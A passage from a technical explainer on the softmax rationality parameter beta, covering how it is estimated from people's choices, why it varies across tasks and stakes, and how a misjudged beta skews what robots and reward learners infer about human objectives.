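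where *t* is the number of steps so far, *k* is the number of dimensions in each action, and the excess cost is how much worse the movement is than the best one for that task, assuming it continues perfectly from now on. This reverses the earlier result that a bell-curve spread of actions costs 1/(2β) on average. The method measures the loss per step and dimension, and solves for beta.

The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely task, up to a maximum of 100%. At an estimated beta of 4, the person contributes a quarter of the movement and the robot three quarters. At 1 or below, the person has full control. These thresholds, like any value of beta, depend on the units of cost. Multiplying every cost by four would turn the estimate of 4 into 1, and the robot would stop helping.

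Zurek and colleagues also simulated a movement towards a goal that the robot didn't know about. The probability of one known goal quickly rose to nearly 100%, so a robot that relied on that probability would have taken control and headed to the wrong place. Beta stayed low for both known goals, so a robot that relied on beta would have left the person in control.

Eleven people then steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. When the robot knew the goal, the method worked about as well as an earlier one, which gave more help as the arm approached the predicted goal. With a goal and a pouring task that the robot didn't know, people pressed fewer keys and followed the intended path more closely than with the earlier method. They did about as well as with no help, because the robot mostly didn't intervene. After the robot learned each new task from five demonstrations per person, its help reduced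 people's effort on both tasks, and they rated it more highly than any of the alternatives.

### How long a robot takes to notice

A robot can lower its confidence only after the person has done something unexpected, and during the delay it acts on bad predictions. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate the shortest possible delay by searching through everything the person could do for the movements that would expose the error fastest. Their robot expects a person in a bookshop to walk to the door, considers betas of 0 and 1, and updates its belief roughly every 0.45 seconds.

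Starting from equal probabilities, the robot needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to reach a 90% probability that beta is 0. At the assumed walking speed, the person can cover up to 1.6 metres in that time. These are best cases, so the robot will often need longer when the person isn't trying to be clear. The delay is shortest in open space near the door, where the person can walk away from it. In a cramped corner, the first few steps may be the same wherever the person is going. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend extra caution in confined spaces.

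The delay is also longer if the robot starts out confident in its model. In the route example, an observer who begins with equal probabilities needs to see two trips by route B to become 90% sure that beta is 0, while one who begins 99% sure that beta is 3 needs to see four.

In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) use a neural network to predict another driver's steering and acceleration as bell curves, then divide the variance by beta. This is equivalent to the earlier shortcut of raising probabilities to the power of beta, so beta works as it does in softmax even though the model has no objective. A beta of 1 leaves the network's prediction unchanged, and the lowest value they allow, 0.03, makes the curve nearly six times as wide.

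In one simulated case, another driver makes an unexpected U-turn from the rightmost lane while the robot car approaches at 21 metres per second. With confidence estimates, the car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and brakes comfortably. Without them, it detects the danger only 10 metres before the line and crashes, because it needs 22 metres to stop even when braking as hard as it can. The car with confidence estimates also avoids a crash with a driver who runs a stop sign. Both results are encouraging, but Nakamura and Bansal chose these cases because they were hard for the network, and tuned the lowest beta to work on them.

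The meaning of a high beta varies between such systems, so comparisons need to account for the difference. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023), an infinite beta spreads the predictions evenly, so a high value means low confidence.

### A careless person or a missing objective?

Calling beta model confidence avoids blaming the person for the model's faults. The name can mislead in the opposite direction, though, because people really do make mistakes. Beta alone can't separate the two explanations, for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose someone makes *n* choices from the same options. Multiplying their softmax probabilities gives

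$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid\beta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(a_1)+\dots+Q(a_n))\big)}{Z^n}$$

where Z, the softmax denominator, doesn't depend on what the person chose. So the belief about beta depends only on the total value of the choices. A walker who takes B four times gets a total of 36, and so does one who takes A three times and C once. Starting from equal probabilities for a beta of 0 and a beta of 3, both walkers leave the observer 99.96% sure that beta is 0. Yet the first looks like someone with a reason to prefer B, and the second like someone who slipped once. The pattern of choices contains a clue that the estimate of beta throws away. (Forgetting old evidence would break the tie, but only by giving more weight to recent trips.)

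The distinction matters little for a drone that only needs to avoid people, because it should keep its distance either way. It matters much more for a robot that helps someone, which should let go of the controls if the person is aiming for a goal it doesn't know, but help more if the person is aiming for a known goal with an unsteady hand. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their system may mistake an extremely noisy operator for someone attempting a new task. It would then stop helping an operator who needs more help.

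Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't tell a missing objective from a case where the objective is right but people don't choose according to softmax.

A high beta can be misleading too, especially when the observer has many objectives to choose from. Suppose the walker takes C to visit a friend, and the observer considers scenery as well as time. The possible betas are again 0 and 3, and all four combinations of objective and beta start out equally likely. After one trip, the probability that beta is 0 is only 41%, compared with 99.998% when time was the only objective. After a second trip by C, it falls to 20%, because the observer has become more confident in the false explanation that the walker has a beta of 3 and takes C for the scenery.

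If the friend then moves to route A and the walker follows, neither objective can explain all three trips, and the probability that beta is 0 rises to 99.99%. Bobu and colleagues suggest this remedy of collecting more varied observations. A false objective may fit a few similar observations, but it is less likely to fit many varied ones. The more flexible the set of objectives, the more data the robot needs to detect that the right one is missing.

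Outside evidence about the source of the error can also help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this idea to language models that learn from people's comparisons. It lowers beta to give less weight to judgements expected to be less faithful to what people really want. A comparison with a beta of zero would have no influence on the reward function. Bobu's robot arm can disregard a puzzling push through the same mechanism, but here the designer has decided in advance that the fault lies in the person's judgement.

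## Can beta be measured in people, and does it stay the same across tasks and stakes?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set people's objective, for example by paying them for every minute they save, and then estimate beta from how often they choose each option. A household robot has to estimate beta while also guessing what the person wants.

### Fitting beta when the values are known

Suppose a person makes *n* independent choices from the same options, and the experimenter knows what each option is worth. The usual method, *maximum likelihood*, picks the beta that makes the observed choices most probable. The logarithm of their probability is

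$$\ln L(\beta)=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q(a_i)-n\ln Z(\beta)$$

where Z is the softmax denominator. The derivative of ln Z is the model's average value, $\bar Q$, so setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q(a_i)=\bar Q(\beta)$$

Beta is set so that the average value the model predicts equals the average value of the person's actual choices. This rule gave the walker with the imaginary roadworks a beta of 0.27.

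With two options one unit apart, the estimate of beta is the logarithm of the observed odds. A walker who takes the better route on 73 days out of 100 has an estimated beta of ln(73/27), or about 0.99. The standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)}$, which is 0.23 here, so any beta between about 0.55 and 1.44 is reasonably compatible with the data. Halving that range would take four times as many days.

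If the walker takes the better route on all 100 days, the estimate is infinite, because every increase in beta makes a perfect record more probable. With one mistake in 100, the estimate is 4.6. A perfect record still gives a lower limit, since a walker with a beta below about 3.5 would have less than a 5% chance of producing it. In short experiments, perfect records often happen by luck. A walker with a beta of 1 has a 21% chance of getting five choices out of five right.

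*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini, a language model, chose between two boxes 20 times for each version of the problem, at three sampling temperatures. At a temperature of zero, its choices were perfectly consistent, so the fitted beta was theoretically infinite. Estimating beta for people runs into the same problem when the questions are easy.

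Measuring beta requires choices hard enough that people sometimes pick the worse option. If one route is ten minutes faster than the other, walkers with betas of 1 and 2 per minute will both almost always take it, so their choices can't be used to tell them apart. For a choice between two options, the most informative gap in value is about 2.4/β, at which the person picks the better option 92% of the time. With 100 choices at that gap, the standard error is 15% of beta, compared with 23% when the gap is 1/β. Experimenters don't know beta in advance, so they use a range of gaps.

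Another remedy is to fit many people at once and assume that their betas come from a common distribution. Someone with a perfect record then gets a high but finite estimate, because the rest of the group's choices also affect it. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, fit their models this way to 548 people. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, which makes them more stable but people look more alike.

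### When people are still learning the values

Many published betas come from tasks in which people learn by trial and error what each option is worth, so the modeller has to estimate the person's changing beliefs as well as beta. A common model updates the estimated value of the chosen option as in the earlier learning example, but without the random slips. The *learning rate*, α, is the fraction of the gap between the current estimate and the new reward that each update closes. Suppose both options start at zero and one of them then pays a reward of 1. Its estimated value becomes α, so the log-odds of choosing it next time are αβ. Someone with a learning rate of 0.8 and a beta of 3 would therefore be as likely to choose it next as someone with a learning rate of 0.4 and a beta of 6. Only longer sequences can distinguish them, because after many rewards both people's estimates of that option's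 value approach 1 and the log-odds approach each person's beta.

Researchers can check whether a task separates the parameters well enough by simulating people with known parameters, fitting the model to the simulated choices and comparing the estimates with the known values. Pike and colleagues ran this check on five tasks. The estimates correlated with the known values above 0.6 for nearly all the parameters, and above 0.75 for most. Because simulated people choose as the model assumes, a successful check shows that the estimation works for real people only if they choose that way too.

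### When nobody knows the values

If the experimenter doesn't know what the options are worth to the person, choices reveal only the product of beta and value. More choices make the estimate of that product more precise, but separating beta from value requires an outside assumption that sets the scale.

One option is *calibration*, in which people first pursue an objective that the experimenter gives them, and the beta fitted to their responses is then used when the reward is unknown. Ghosal and colleagues calibrate with five responses to each of four randomly chosen reward functions. In their study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards in a simple navigation task. For each reward, they used the beta fitted to that person's responses to the other four. They fitted demonstrations and comparisons separately, which made sense because slippery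 controls made the demonstrations difficult, whereas people answered the comparisons almost perfectly.

Calibration assumes that people adopt the assigned objective as their own and that they pursue their real objectives with the same beta. Ghosal and colleagues point out the first assumption and regard how to obtain beta in practice as an open question. They also tested in simulation whether the fitted beta stays the same across rewards when people don't follow the softmax rule. It hardly changed for simulated people who undervalued the future, but it varied much more for those who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. So a beta fitted on one objective may be wrong for the next, even if the person makes the same kind of mistake in both.

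The modeller can also choose a fixed scale for the rewards, as Bobu and colleagues did by giving every candidate objective weights of the same overall size. Ghosal and colleagues mention a related approach, averaging over the possible rewards while fitting beta. Averaging works only if the list of possible rewards or their prior probabilities favour a particular scale. If the list contains route values of 10, 9 and 6, and also 20, 18 and 12, the same choices fit the first set at one beta and the second equally well at half that beta.

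An error in estimating beta causes an error in the estimated rewards. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a system that learns several people's rewards from their stated preferences. The system divides each person's fitted weights by an estimate of that person's beta. If the true beta is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, every difference in reward comes out 25% too large. Dividing by a beta near zero would greatly magnify any error, which is why the paper's guarantees require people to be at least somewhat rational.

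Finally, the modeller can assume that several people share one objective. This determines the ratios between their betas but not their absolute sizes. If Ana's log-odds are twice Ben's for every pair of routes, her beta is twice his, whatever a minute is worth. The same is true when beta varies between judgements, as in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Doubling every beta would halve the learned rewards, so only the ratios affect how those rewards rank the options.

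We can partly test the assumption that Ana and Ben share an objective by comparing their choices across several pairs of routes. If Ana's log-odds are twice Ben's for one pair and half of his for another, no choice of beta for each person can fit both to a single objective. But even if the ratio is constant, Ana may just care more, as noted earlier.

### Consistency or taste?

Economists who study travel and consumer choices usually call the coefficient *scale*, and they have argued about this problem for decades. In 1993, Swait and Louviere proposed a way to test whether the weights fitted to one set of choices are a multiple of those fitted to another. If they are, a difference in scale can account for the whole difference between the two sets; otherwise, tastes must differ too.

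Beta is harder to measure when people's tastes differ. Suppose three walkers care about minutes saved and about scenery, which the modeller scores in points. Each fitted weight below is beta multiplied by the walker's taste for that attribute.

| Walker | Weight per minute | Weight per scenery point | Beta if a minute is worth 1 | Beta if a scenery point is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
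| Ben | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ana's beta is twice Ben's in both of the right-hand columns, because they trade minutes against scenery at the same rate. Cleo's beta is twice Ben's if the modeller measures value in minutes, but half of Ben's if the modeller measures it in scenery. If the modeller instead fixes the sum of the squared weights, Ben and Cleo have the same beta. The choices are the same in every case. Repeating the questions to see how often people change their minds doesn't settle the comparison either, because the chance of a change depends on the same products of beta and the weights.

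Some choice models try to separate scale from tastes by letting both vary from person to person. In *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, Hess and Rose call these attempts misguided. They accept that some people are probably more consistent than others, but they argue that the rival models are different ways of writing down the same variation in the fitted weights, so a better fit doesn't show how much of that variation is due to consistency.

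In *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2017) explain how differences in beta can be confused with differences in taste. A *mixed logit* model lets each weight vary across the population. If some people have higher betas, all of their weights are larger, so the weights for minutes and scenery are correlated. But the weights would also be correlated if people who dislike long walks tended to love scenery. Hess and Train show that mixed logit already allows for both explanations. The *generalized multinomial logit* is a restricted version with a separate scale term. In its usual form, it allows only for correlation due to scale, so it can attribute correlation that comes from taste to differences in consistency.

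This matters little for predicting choices, because predictions depend only on the products of beta and value. But the data alone can't show that Cleo is more rational than Ben. That claim also needs a reason, from outside the data, for measuring value in minutes.

### Do choices sharpen when the stakes rise?

If beta is constant for a given person, multiplying every payoff by four should have the same effect as multiplying beta by four. This is one of the few predictions about beta that experimenters can test directly, because they control the payoffs.

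McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, tested how the size of payoffs affects behaviour in two-player games where each player has two moves and equilibrium requires randomising. In a simple game of this kind, two players each show heads or tails. The first player gets 4 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, while the second gets 1 if the coins differ. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player shows heads half the time and the second player 20% of the time. Multiplying all the payoffs by four doesn't change this equilibrium.

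Raising the payoffs changes the prediction of the quantal response equilibrium, in which both players choose by softmax. At a beta of 1, the first player shows heads 72% of the time and the second 39%. With payoffs four times as large and the same beta, these fall to 65% and 23%, which are both closer to the Nash equilibrium.

McKelvey and colleagues found little support for the predicted effects of payoff size. This could be because beta falls as payoffs rise, as it would if people did a fixed amount of thinking or judged payoffs relative to the others on offer. But the prediction also assumes that four times the money is worth four times as much to the players. If it is worth only twice as much, a constant beta predicts a smaller change. The prediction further assumes that people anticipate each other's errors correctly. A failure of any of these assumptions could produce the same result.

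They also found that the model fitted significantly better when it allowed players to have different betas. Differences between people can hide the effect of stakes even if nobody's beta changes. Suppose half of a group have a beta of 0 and half a beta of 3, and everyone chooses between two options whose values differ by one unit. Together they choose the better option 73% of the time, as they would if everyone had a beta of 0.98. With stakes four times as high, that single beta predicts 98%, but the group reaches only 75%, because half were already nearly perfect and the other half still choose at random.

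An experimenter who fitted one beta to this group at each level of stakes would conclude that beta had dropped from 0.98 to 0.27. To test whether beta is constant, an experimenter therefore needs enough choices from each person to fit a separate beta for that person at more than one level of stakes.

### Time, instructions and place

Under Ortega and Braun's sampling rule, time pressure should lower beta because the walker can sample fewer routes before picking the best one. The walker's average result matches a beta of 2.3 with time for six random samples, 0.8 with time for three, and zero with time for only one. Beta would then depend on the time available as much as on the walker. But this prediction assumes that people keep the same method when they hurry. If the walker falls back on habit instead, choices could become both more consistent and worse.

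Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, list the available time, the difficulty of the problem and the person's abilities among the limits on rationality, but they measure how consistency varies from one situation to another within a task. They use recordings of 45 people who each played 16 versions of a grid game, 720 runs in all. The player walks to one of several workstations while a computer-controlled partner tries to work out which tool to bring.

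Hanina and colleagues give each square of the grid its own coefficient, based on how often players on that square moved along a shortest path to the goal. Players visited 399 squares. Nearly every move was optimal in about 60% of these squares, between 50% and 90% of moves were optimal in about 30%, and almost no moves were optimal in about 10%. Hanina and colleagues conclude that the players' rationality varied considerably from square to square.

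That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Most of the squares with scores near zero were visited only once, by a player who made a poor move there, and a square with one visit can only score 0% or 100%. Even with plenty of data, a constant beta predicts different shares of optimal moves on different squares, because the gaps in value between moves differ. The formula that converts shares into coefficients ignores the size of these gaps. It also gives a coefficient of zero to someone who never makes the best move, whereas a softmax player with a beta of zero makes it as often as someone choosing at random.

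The same recordings do suggest that beta depends on circumstances. The experiment that produced them gave people different instructions for the same game, and people generally played less optimally when the instructions were more elaborate. A beta fitted to people with simpler instructions would have been too high for those with more elaborate ones.

### The same people in several tasks

Researchers often assume that a person's parameters carry over from one task to another. *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (2025) proposes estimating how temperature varies among players in one test game, then using that distribution to predict what similar people will do in other games. (The paper treats infinite temperature as perfect rationality, the reverse of the usual convention.) Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021), in *What do reinforcement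 learning models measure?*, warn against relying on this assumption. They point out that average learning rates in similar groups of adults have ranged from 0.05 to 0.7 across studies, depending on the task and the model.

The best way to test the assumption is to give the same people several tasks. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session.

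- In the butterfly task, each of four butterflies preferred one of two flowers. The right flower paid off 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%.
- In the box task, one of two boxes held a gold coin 75% of the time and the other never did. The boxes swapped roles without warning.
- In the memory task, people learned which of three buttons went with each of two to five pictures, and the feedback was always accurate.

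The average temperature, 1/β, was 0.095 in the butterfly task and 0.33 in the box task, which gives betas of about 10.5 and 3. If a reward counts as one unit in both tasks, a typical person would choose an option that seemed better by 0.1 units 74% of the time in the butterfly task and 58% of the time in the box task. Eckstein and colleagues found that temperature differed more between the tasks than between people doing the same task. They suggest that people explored more in the box task because the boxes kept swapping.

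Learning rates may explain another part of the difference in beta. The average learning rate from rewards was 0.22 in the butterfly task and 0.77 in the box task. Multiplying each by the corresponding beta gives about 2.3 both times, so the two models predict about the same response to a single reward despite the threefold difference in beta. This could be a coincidence, since the calculation uses group averages, but it illustrates why a beta from a learning task is hard to interpret without its learning rate.

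People's positions relative to each other carried over somewhat better. After controlling for age, a person whose choices were noisier than average by one standard deviation in the butterfly task was noisier by about 0.28 standard deviations in the box task. The figure was 0.19 between the butterfly and memory tasks, and close to zero between the box and memory tasks, which had the least in common. Noise also fell with age in a similar way in all three tasks. (The memory task used a different measure of noise, the share of purely random choices, so its raw values aren't comparable with the others.)

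Weak correlations like these could result from imprecise estimates. To check, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who kept the same parameters in every task and analysed the simulated data in the same way as the real data. For noise, the correlations were significantly lower among real people than among simulated ones in two of the three pairs of tasks. In the third pair, the butterfly and memory tasks, the correlation was about as strong as the method could have detected.

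Pike and colleagues obtained a similar result with adults and a different set of tasks. The two most closely related inverse temperatures, with a correlation of 0.23, came from a task with four doors, whose chances of winning and losing drifted over time, and a task with two slot machines. The correlation rose to 0.35 when a joint model accounted for the uncertainty in each person's estimates, so imprecise measurement explains some, but far from all, of why the correlation was weak. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that someone in the more consistent half of the group in one task has a 61% chance of being in the more consistent half in the other.

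Inverse temperatures were still more closely related across tasks than the other parameters were, since learning rates showed no such relationship. When Pike and colleagues looked for common factors behind all the parameters, the inverse temperatures seemed to form a group of their own. But in data from a second session, grouping the parameters by task fitted better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure, and neither grouping fitted well. There may be a general tendency to choose consistently, but most of what beta measures seems to be specific to the task.

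Estimates are more stable within a task. Pike and colleagues retested 115 of their participants two weeks later. Across all parameters, including learning rates, the average correlation between sessions was 0.43 with separate estimates and 0.64 with the joint model. But in one task, three of the four parameters showed no reliability.

In *Prefrontal cortex stimulation normalizes deficient adaptive learning from outcome contingencies*, the researchers fitted a single beta (inverse temperature) to all six blocks of a learning task, partly because an earlier study of healthy volunteers had found no change between blocks. This model captured the expected differences between healthy volunteers and people with low mood, while a model with a separate beta for each block didn't. The researchers hadn't planned to use the simpler model, so this result is modest evidence that beta stays constant within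 a session.

Beta also varies a good deal between people doing the same task. In the reward-learning task of *Positive affect modulates memory by regulating the influence of reward prediction errors*, the average inverse temperature was 4.9, with a spread of 2.9, so a population average would describe many individuals badly. If two options differed by 0.3 in estimated value, a person with a beta of 2 would pick the better one 65% of the time, and a person with a beta of 7.8 would pick it 91% of the time.

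It makes little sense to compare these values with betas from goal-inference experiments, such as those in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), because beta there describes how rational an observer assumes someone else to be. A person could be careless in their own decisions and still expect others to be precise.

### Which comparisons are legitimate?

Beta is safest to compare between two sets of choices that the same person makes in the same task with the same payoffs. The units, options and model of values are then fixed, so a change in beta means that the choices follow the payoffs more or less closely than before. Tiredness, practice or a loss of interest in the money could still cause that change.

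Comparing two people in the same task is also reasonable, as long as the estimates are precise enough and the conclusion is about how closely they follow the payoffs, not how rational they are. Suppose Ana takes the better route on 82 days out of 100 and Ben on 73, and the better route is worth one unit more. Their estimated betas are 1.5 and 1.0, but the difference is only one and a half times its standard error, which isn't enough to conclude that Ana is more consistent.

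Beta measured in one task weakly predicts who will choose more consistently in a similar task. It may be useful for comparing age groups, where individual errors average out, but it is a poor basis for judging one person. Raw beta values shouldn't be compared across tasks with different payoffs or learning models. Comparing predictions is more informative, such as how often each person would choose an option that beats the alternative by 10% of the maximum reward.

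Using a beta from one setting to predict choices in another assumes more than any of these comparisons, because beta's numerical value has to carry over. Beta differed threefold between the butterfly and box tasks, even though the same people did both in a single session, and the experiments on payoffs give little reason to expect it to stay constant when the stakes change. A modeller who needs beta for a new task should collect at least some choices in that task, at the stakes people will face.

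## What happens to inferred objectives when the assumed beta is too high or too low?

The beta that an observer assumes sets how much each choice counts as evidence. Take the earlier observer who wonders whether a walker wants to save time, and values routes A, B and C at 10, 9 and 6, or wants scenery, and values them at 6, 9 and 10. Both objectives contain the same three numbers, so their softmax denominators are equal and cancel when the observer compares them. For a trip by route C, this leaves

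$$\ln\frac{P(C\mid\text{scenery})}{P(C\mid\text{time})}=\hat\beta\,(10-6)=4\hat\beta$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the assumed beta. Doubling it doubles the log-odds, as if the walker had made the same trip twice.

Suppose the walker's true beta is 0.3. A time-saver with this beta takes C on 15% of trips and a scenery-lover on 49%, so after one trip by C the observer should give scenery a probability of 77%. An observer who assumes a beta of 3 gives that trip ten times the weight and arrives at 99.9994%. If half of all walkers are time-savers, this observer will be nearly certain and wrong after 23% of such trips. An observer who assumes a beta of 0.03 reaches only 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

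A wrong beta can also change which objective looks best when the objectives use different sets of values. Suppose the observer compares the time-saver's objective with one that values routes A, B and C at 10, 9 and 10. The walker is really a time-saver with a beta of 0.5. In ten trips, the walker takes A six times, B three times and C once, which is about what this objective and beta predict.

| Assumed beta | Probability that the walker is a time-saver |
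|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61% |
| 0.5 (the true value) | 88% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.5% |

Each trip by A or B counts in favour of the time-saver, but by a factor that never exceeds 2. The trip by C counts against the time-saver by a factor that grows exponentially with the assumed beta. At a beta of 3, that factor is more than 80,000, which outweighs the other nine trips combined. The observer therefore mistakes a slip for a preference.

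Watching for longer doesn't help if the observer assumes a beta of 3, because each further trip multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong objective by about 1.3 on average. With an assumed beta of 0.05, the evidence favours the right objective but builds up slowly.

### Fitted and default betas

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a wrong beta harms the inferred objective in simulated grids of 10 by 10 tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. An objective gives each colour a reward, and the squares of the four rewards add up to one. The learner starts with 1,000 candidate objectives and receives five pieces of feedback. Each piece is a demonstration of a path, a comparison between two paths, or a stop, where the simulated person halts a path when they choose.

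Ghosal and colleagues compared three learners. One assumed a beta of 1, another used a beta fitted to separate calibration data, and the third was given the true beta. For each learner, they found the best path under its average estimate of the rewards and measured that path's *regret*. Regret is 0 if the path is as good as one planned with the true objective, and 1 if it is no better than random movement.

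When the simulated people were much noisier than a beta of 1 implies, the learner that assumed this default value did much worse than the others. The learner that fitted beta did about as well as the one that knew the true value. When people were more precise than the default implies, assuming the default barely increased regret.

However, the default learner's reward estimates were less accurate in that second case. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that one reason is that rewards can differ by a constant and still lead to the same behaviour. Another likely reason is that an uncertain learner averages many conflicting objectives, which shrinks its estimates towards zero without necessarily changing which path looks best.

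They also simulated people with systematic biases, who chose by softmax with a beta of 1 but used distorted values. Some undervalued the future, some cared mostly about the best moment of a path, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting beta to demonstrations reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism or pessimism. With the first two biases combined, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted learner and 0.05 for a learner with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

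Fitting beta can't identify a person's objective when their behaviour is about equally consistent with every candidate, as happened with some strong biases. With extremely short-sighted people, the softmax model fitted the demonstrations closely under every candidate objective, but the learner that fitted beta still did worse than the one with the perfect model.

In the seven-person study described earlier, fitting beta gave significantly lower regret than using the default value for the difficult demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for the easy comparisons (p = 0.34). The benefit was clearest when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The error bars treat the 35 trials as independent, although each person contributed five. If the significance tests do the same, they overstate the strength of the evidence.

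### Choosing what to ask

A learner that picks its own questions uses the assumed beta twice, to predict which question will be most informative and to interpret the answer. A demonstration can be more informative than a comparison because the person picks one path out of all the possible ones, but Ghosal and colleagues found that this holds only at high values of beta. At low values, comparisons were more informative, even when people were equally noisy in both.

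Suppose a town has 100 routes, eight of them scenic. One of the scenic routes is the walker's favourite, worth one unit more than each of the other 99, but the observer doesn't know which of the eight it is. The observer can watch the walker choose freely among all 100 routes or ask the walker to choose between two of the scenic ones.

| True beta | Information from a free choice | Information from a comparison |
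|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 6 | 2.3 bits | 0.24 bits |

At a beta of 1, the walker's free choice is usually one of the 92 routes that are never anyone's favourite, so the observer learns nothing from it. The comparison excludes those routes. At a beta of 6, the walker takes their favourite 80% of the time, so the observer can nearly identify it from a free choice, while the comparison usually involves two routes that the walker values equally.

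A wrong beta can therefore lead the learner to ask the wrong question. In one simulation, the true betas were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct betas to choose questions was especially important, because the default made comparisons seem less informative than they were. In another simulation, the default of 10 was too high for every kind of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable. Using the correct betas to interpret the answers mattered more in that case than using them to choose the questions.

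### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when a good estimate of beta isn't available. Their experiments support this advice, but the three mathematical propositions they offer to explain it are weaker than they look.

The first claim is that if a person chooses perfectly, the true objective is among the best fits whatever beta the learner assumes. The proof compares objectives only by the value they give to the chosen option and leaves out the softmax denominator, which also depends on the objective.

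Suppose two options are truly worth 1 and 0.5, and a rival hypothesis puts them at 1 and 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first option. The two hypotheses give this choice the probabilities

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.5\hat\beta)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\hat\beta)}$$

The rival hypothesis gives the correct choice a higher probability at every positive, finite beta. At an assumed beta of 1, that probability is 73% under the rival and 62% under the other hypothesis, so ten correct choices favour the rival by 5 to 1, and each further correct choice raises those odds. The observer expects mistakes, sees none, and concludes that the gap between the options is large. Rescaling both hypotheses to the same overall size, as in the experiments, doesn't remove the problem.

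Raising the assumed beta reduces this error. At a beta of 10, the same ten choices favour the rival by only 1.07 to 1, and the ratio approaches 1 to 1 as beta increases. So for a person who makes no mistakes, a low guess distorts the inferred values more than a high one.

The distortion doesn't affect a choice between these two options, because both hypotheses rank the first one higher. This helps explain why a low beta raised regret so little. The distortion matters when a choice depends on how much better the first option is. If the first option later carries a known penalty of 0.75, the person would prefer the second, but a robot that had learned the rival values would pick the first.

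The proof of the next proposition, that a learner becomes more confident as its assumed beta rises, covers only the two extremes. At a beta of zero the learner keeps its prior, and at infinity it keeps only the objectives for which the chosen option is best. Between these extremes, confidence can fall as beta rises. In the ten-trip example, the observer is 88% sure of the time-saver at a beta of 0.5, evenly divided at about 1.5, and more than 99% sure of the wrong objective at 3.

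Finally, Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true objective has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. They claim that the likelihood itself falls exponentially, but it can rise at first, as the predicted share of route B did in the table of three routes. The bound is still enough to explain why overestimating beta is dangerous, because the likelihood of a rival objective that ranks the chosen option first doesn't fall in the same way.

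Guessing a low beta is therefore sensible when people are noisy, data are scarce and the learner needs only to identify the best option. It is less safe when the learner must weigh the inferred values against known downsides. It can also make the inference worse when the learner combines several kinds of feedback, because underweighting reliable comparisons gives noisy demonstrations too much influence.

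### When the scale of rewards is free

With unlimited data, a wrong beta can be harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner using the softmax model still ranks all policies (rules for how to act in every situation) correctly if beta is its only mistake. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the person's exact choice probabilities and may infer any reward function.

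Choices depend only on the product of beta and value, so a learner that assumes the wrong beta can still reproduce the behaviour exactly by rescaling the rewards. If the true beta is β and the learner assumes $\hat\beta$, the learner multiplies every reward by $\beta/\hat\beta$, which is positive and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This also works for sequences of choices, because the optimal action values scale by the same factor. Skalse and Abate prove the equivalent result for people who choose by soft values, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates it for softmax.

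This theorem is consistent with the ten-trip example, in which more data made the observer more certain of the wrong objective. That observer had only two objectives to choose from, both on a fixed scale. At an assumed beta of 3, the objective that fits a time-saver with a beta of 0.5 has gaps one sixth as large as the true ones. That objective wasn't one of the two, so the observer chose one with the wrong shape. Ghosal and colleagues also fix the overall size of the rewards, so their learners can't compensate for a wrong beta by rescaling them. A prior that strongly favours rewards of a certain size has a similar effect until there are enough data to overcome it.

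The theorem also holds only if all the choices share one beta. If a learner uses a default of 1 for demonstrations with a true beta of 0.1 and comparisons with a true beta of 10, it would have to shrink the rewards tenfold to fit the demonstrations and enlarge them tenfold to fit the comparisons, so no single scale fits both. The same problem arises when beta varies from one comparison to the next.

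Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner must rank every policy correctly, a wrong beta is the only mistake about the person that the softmax model tolerates. If the learner only has to identify the best policies in the environment where it watched the person, the person need not follow softmax, as long as they take the best action most often in every situation and every other action occasionally. The walker who believes in the roadworks does not meet even this condition, because they choose B most often.

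### How small errors become large ones

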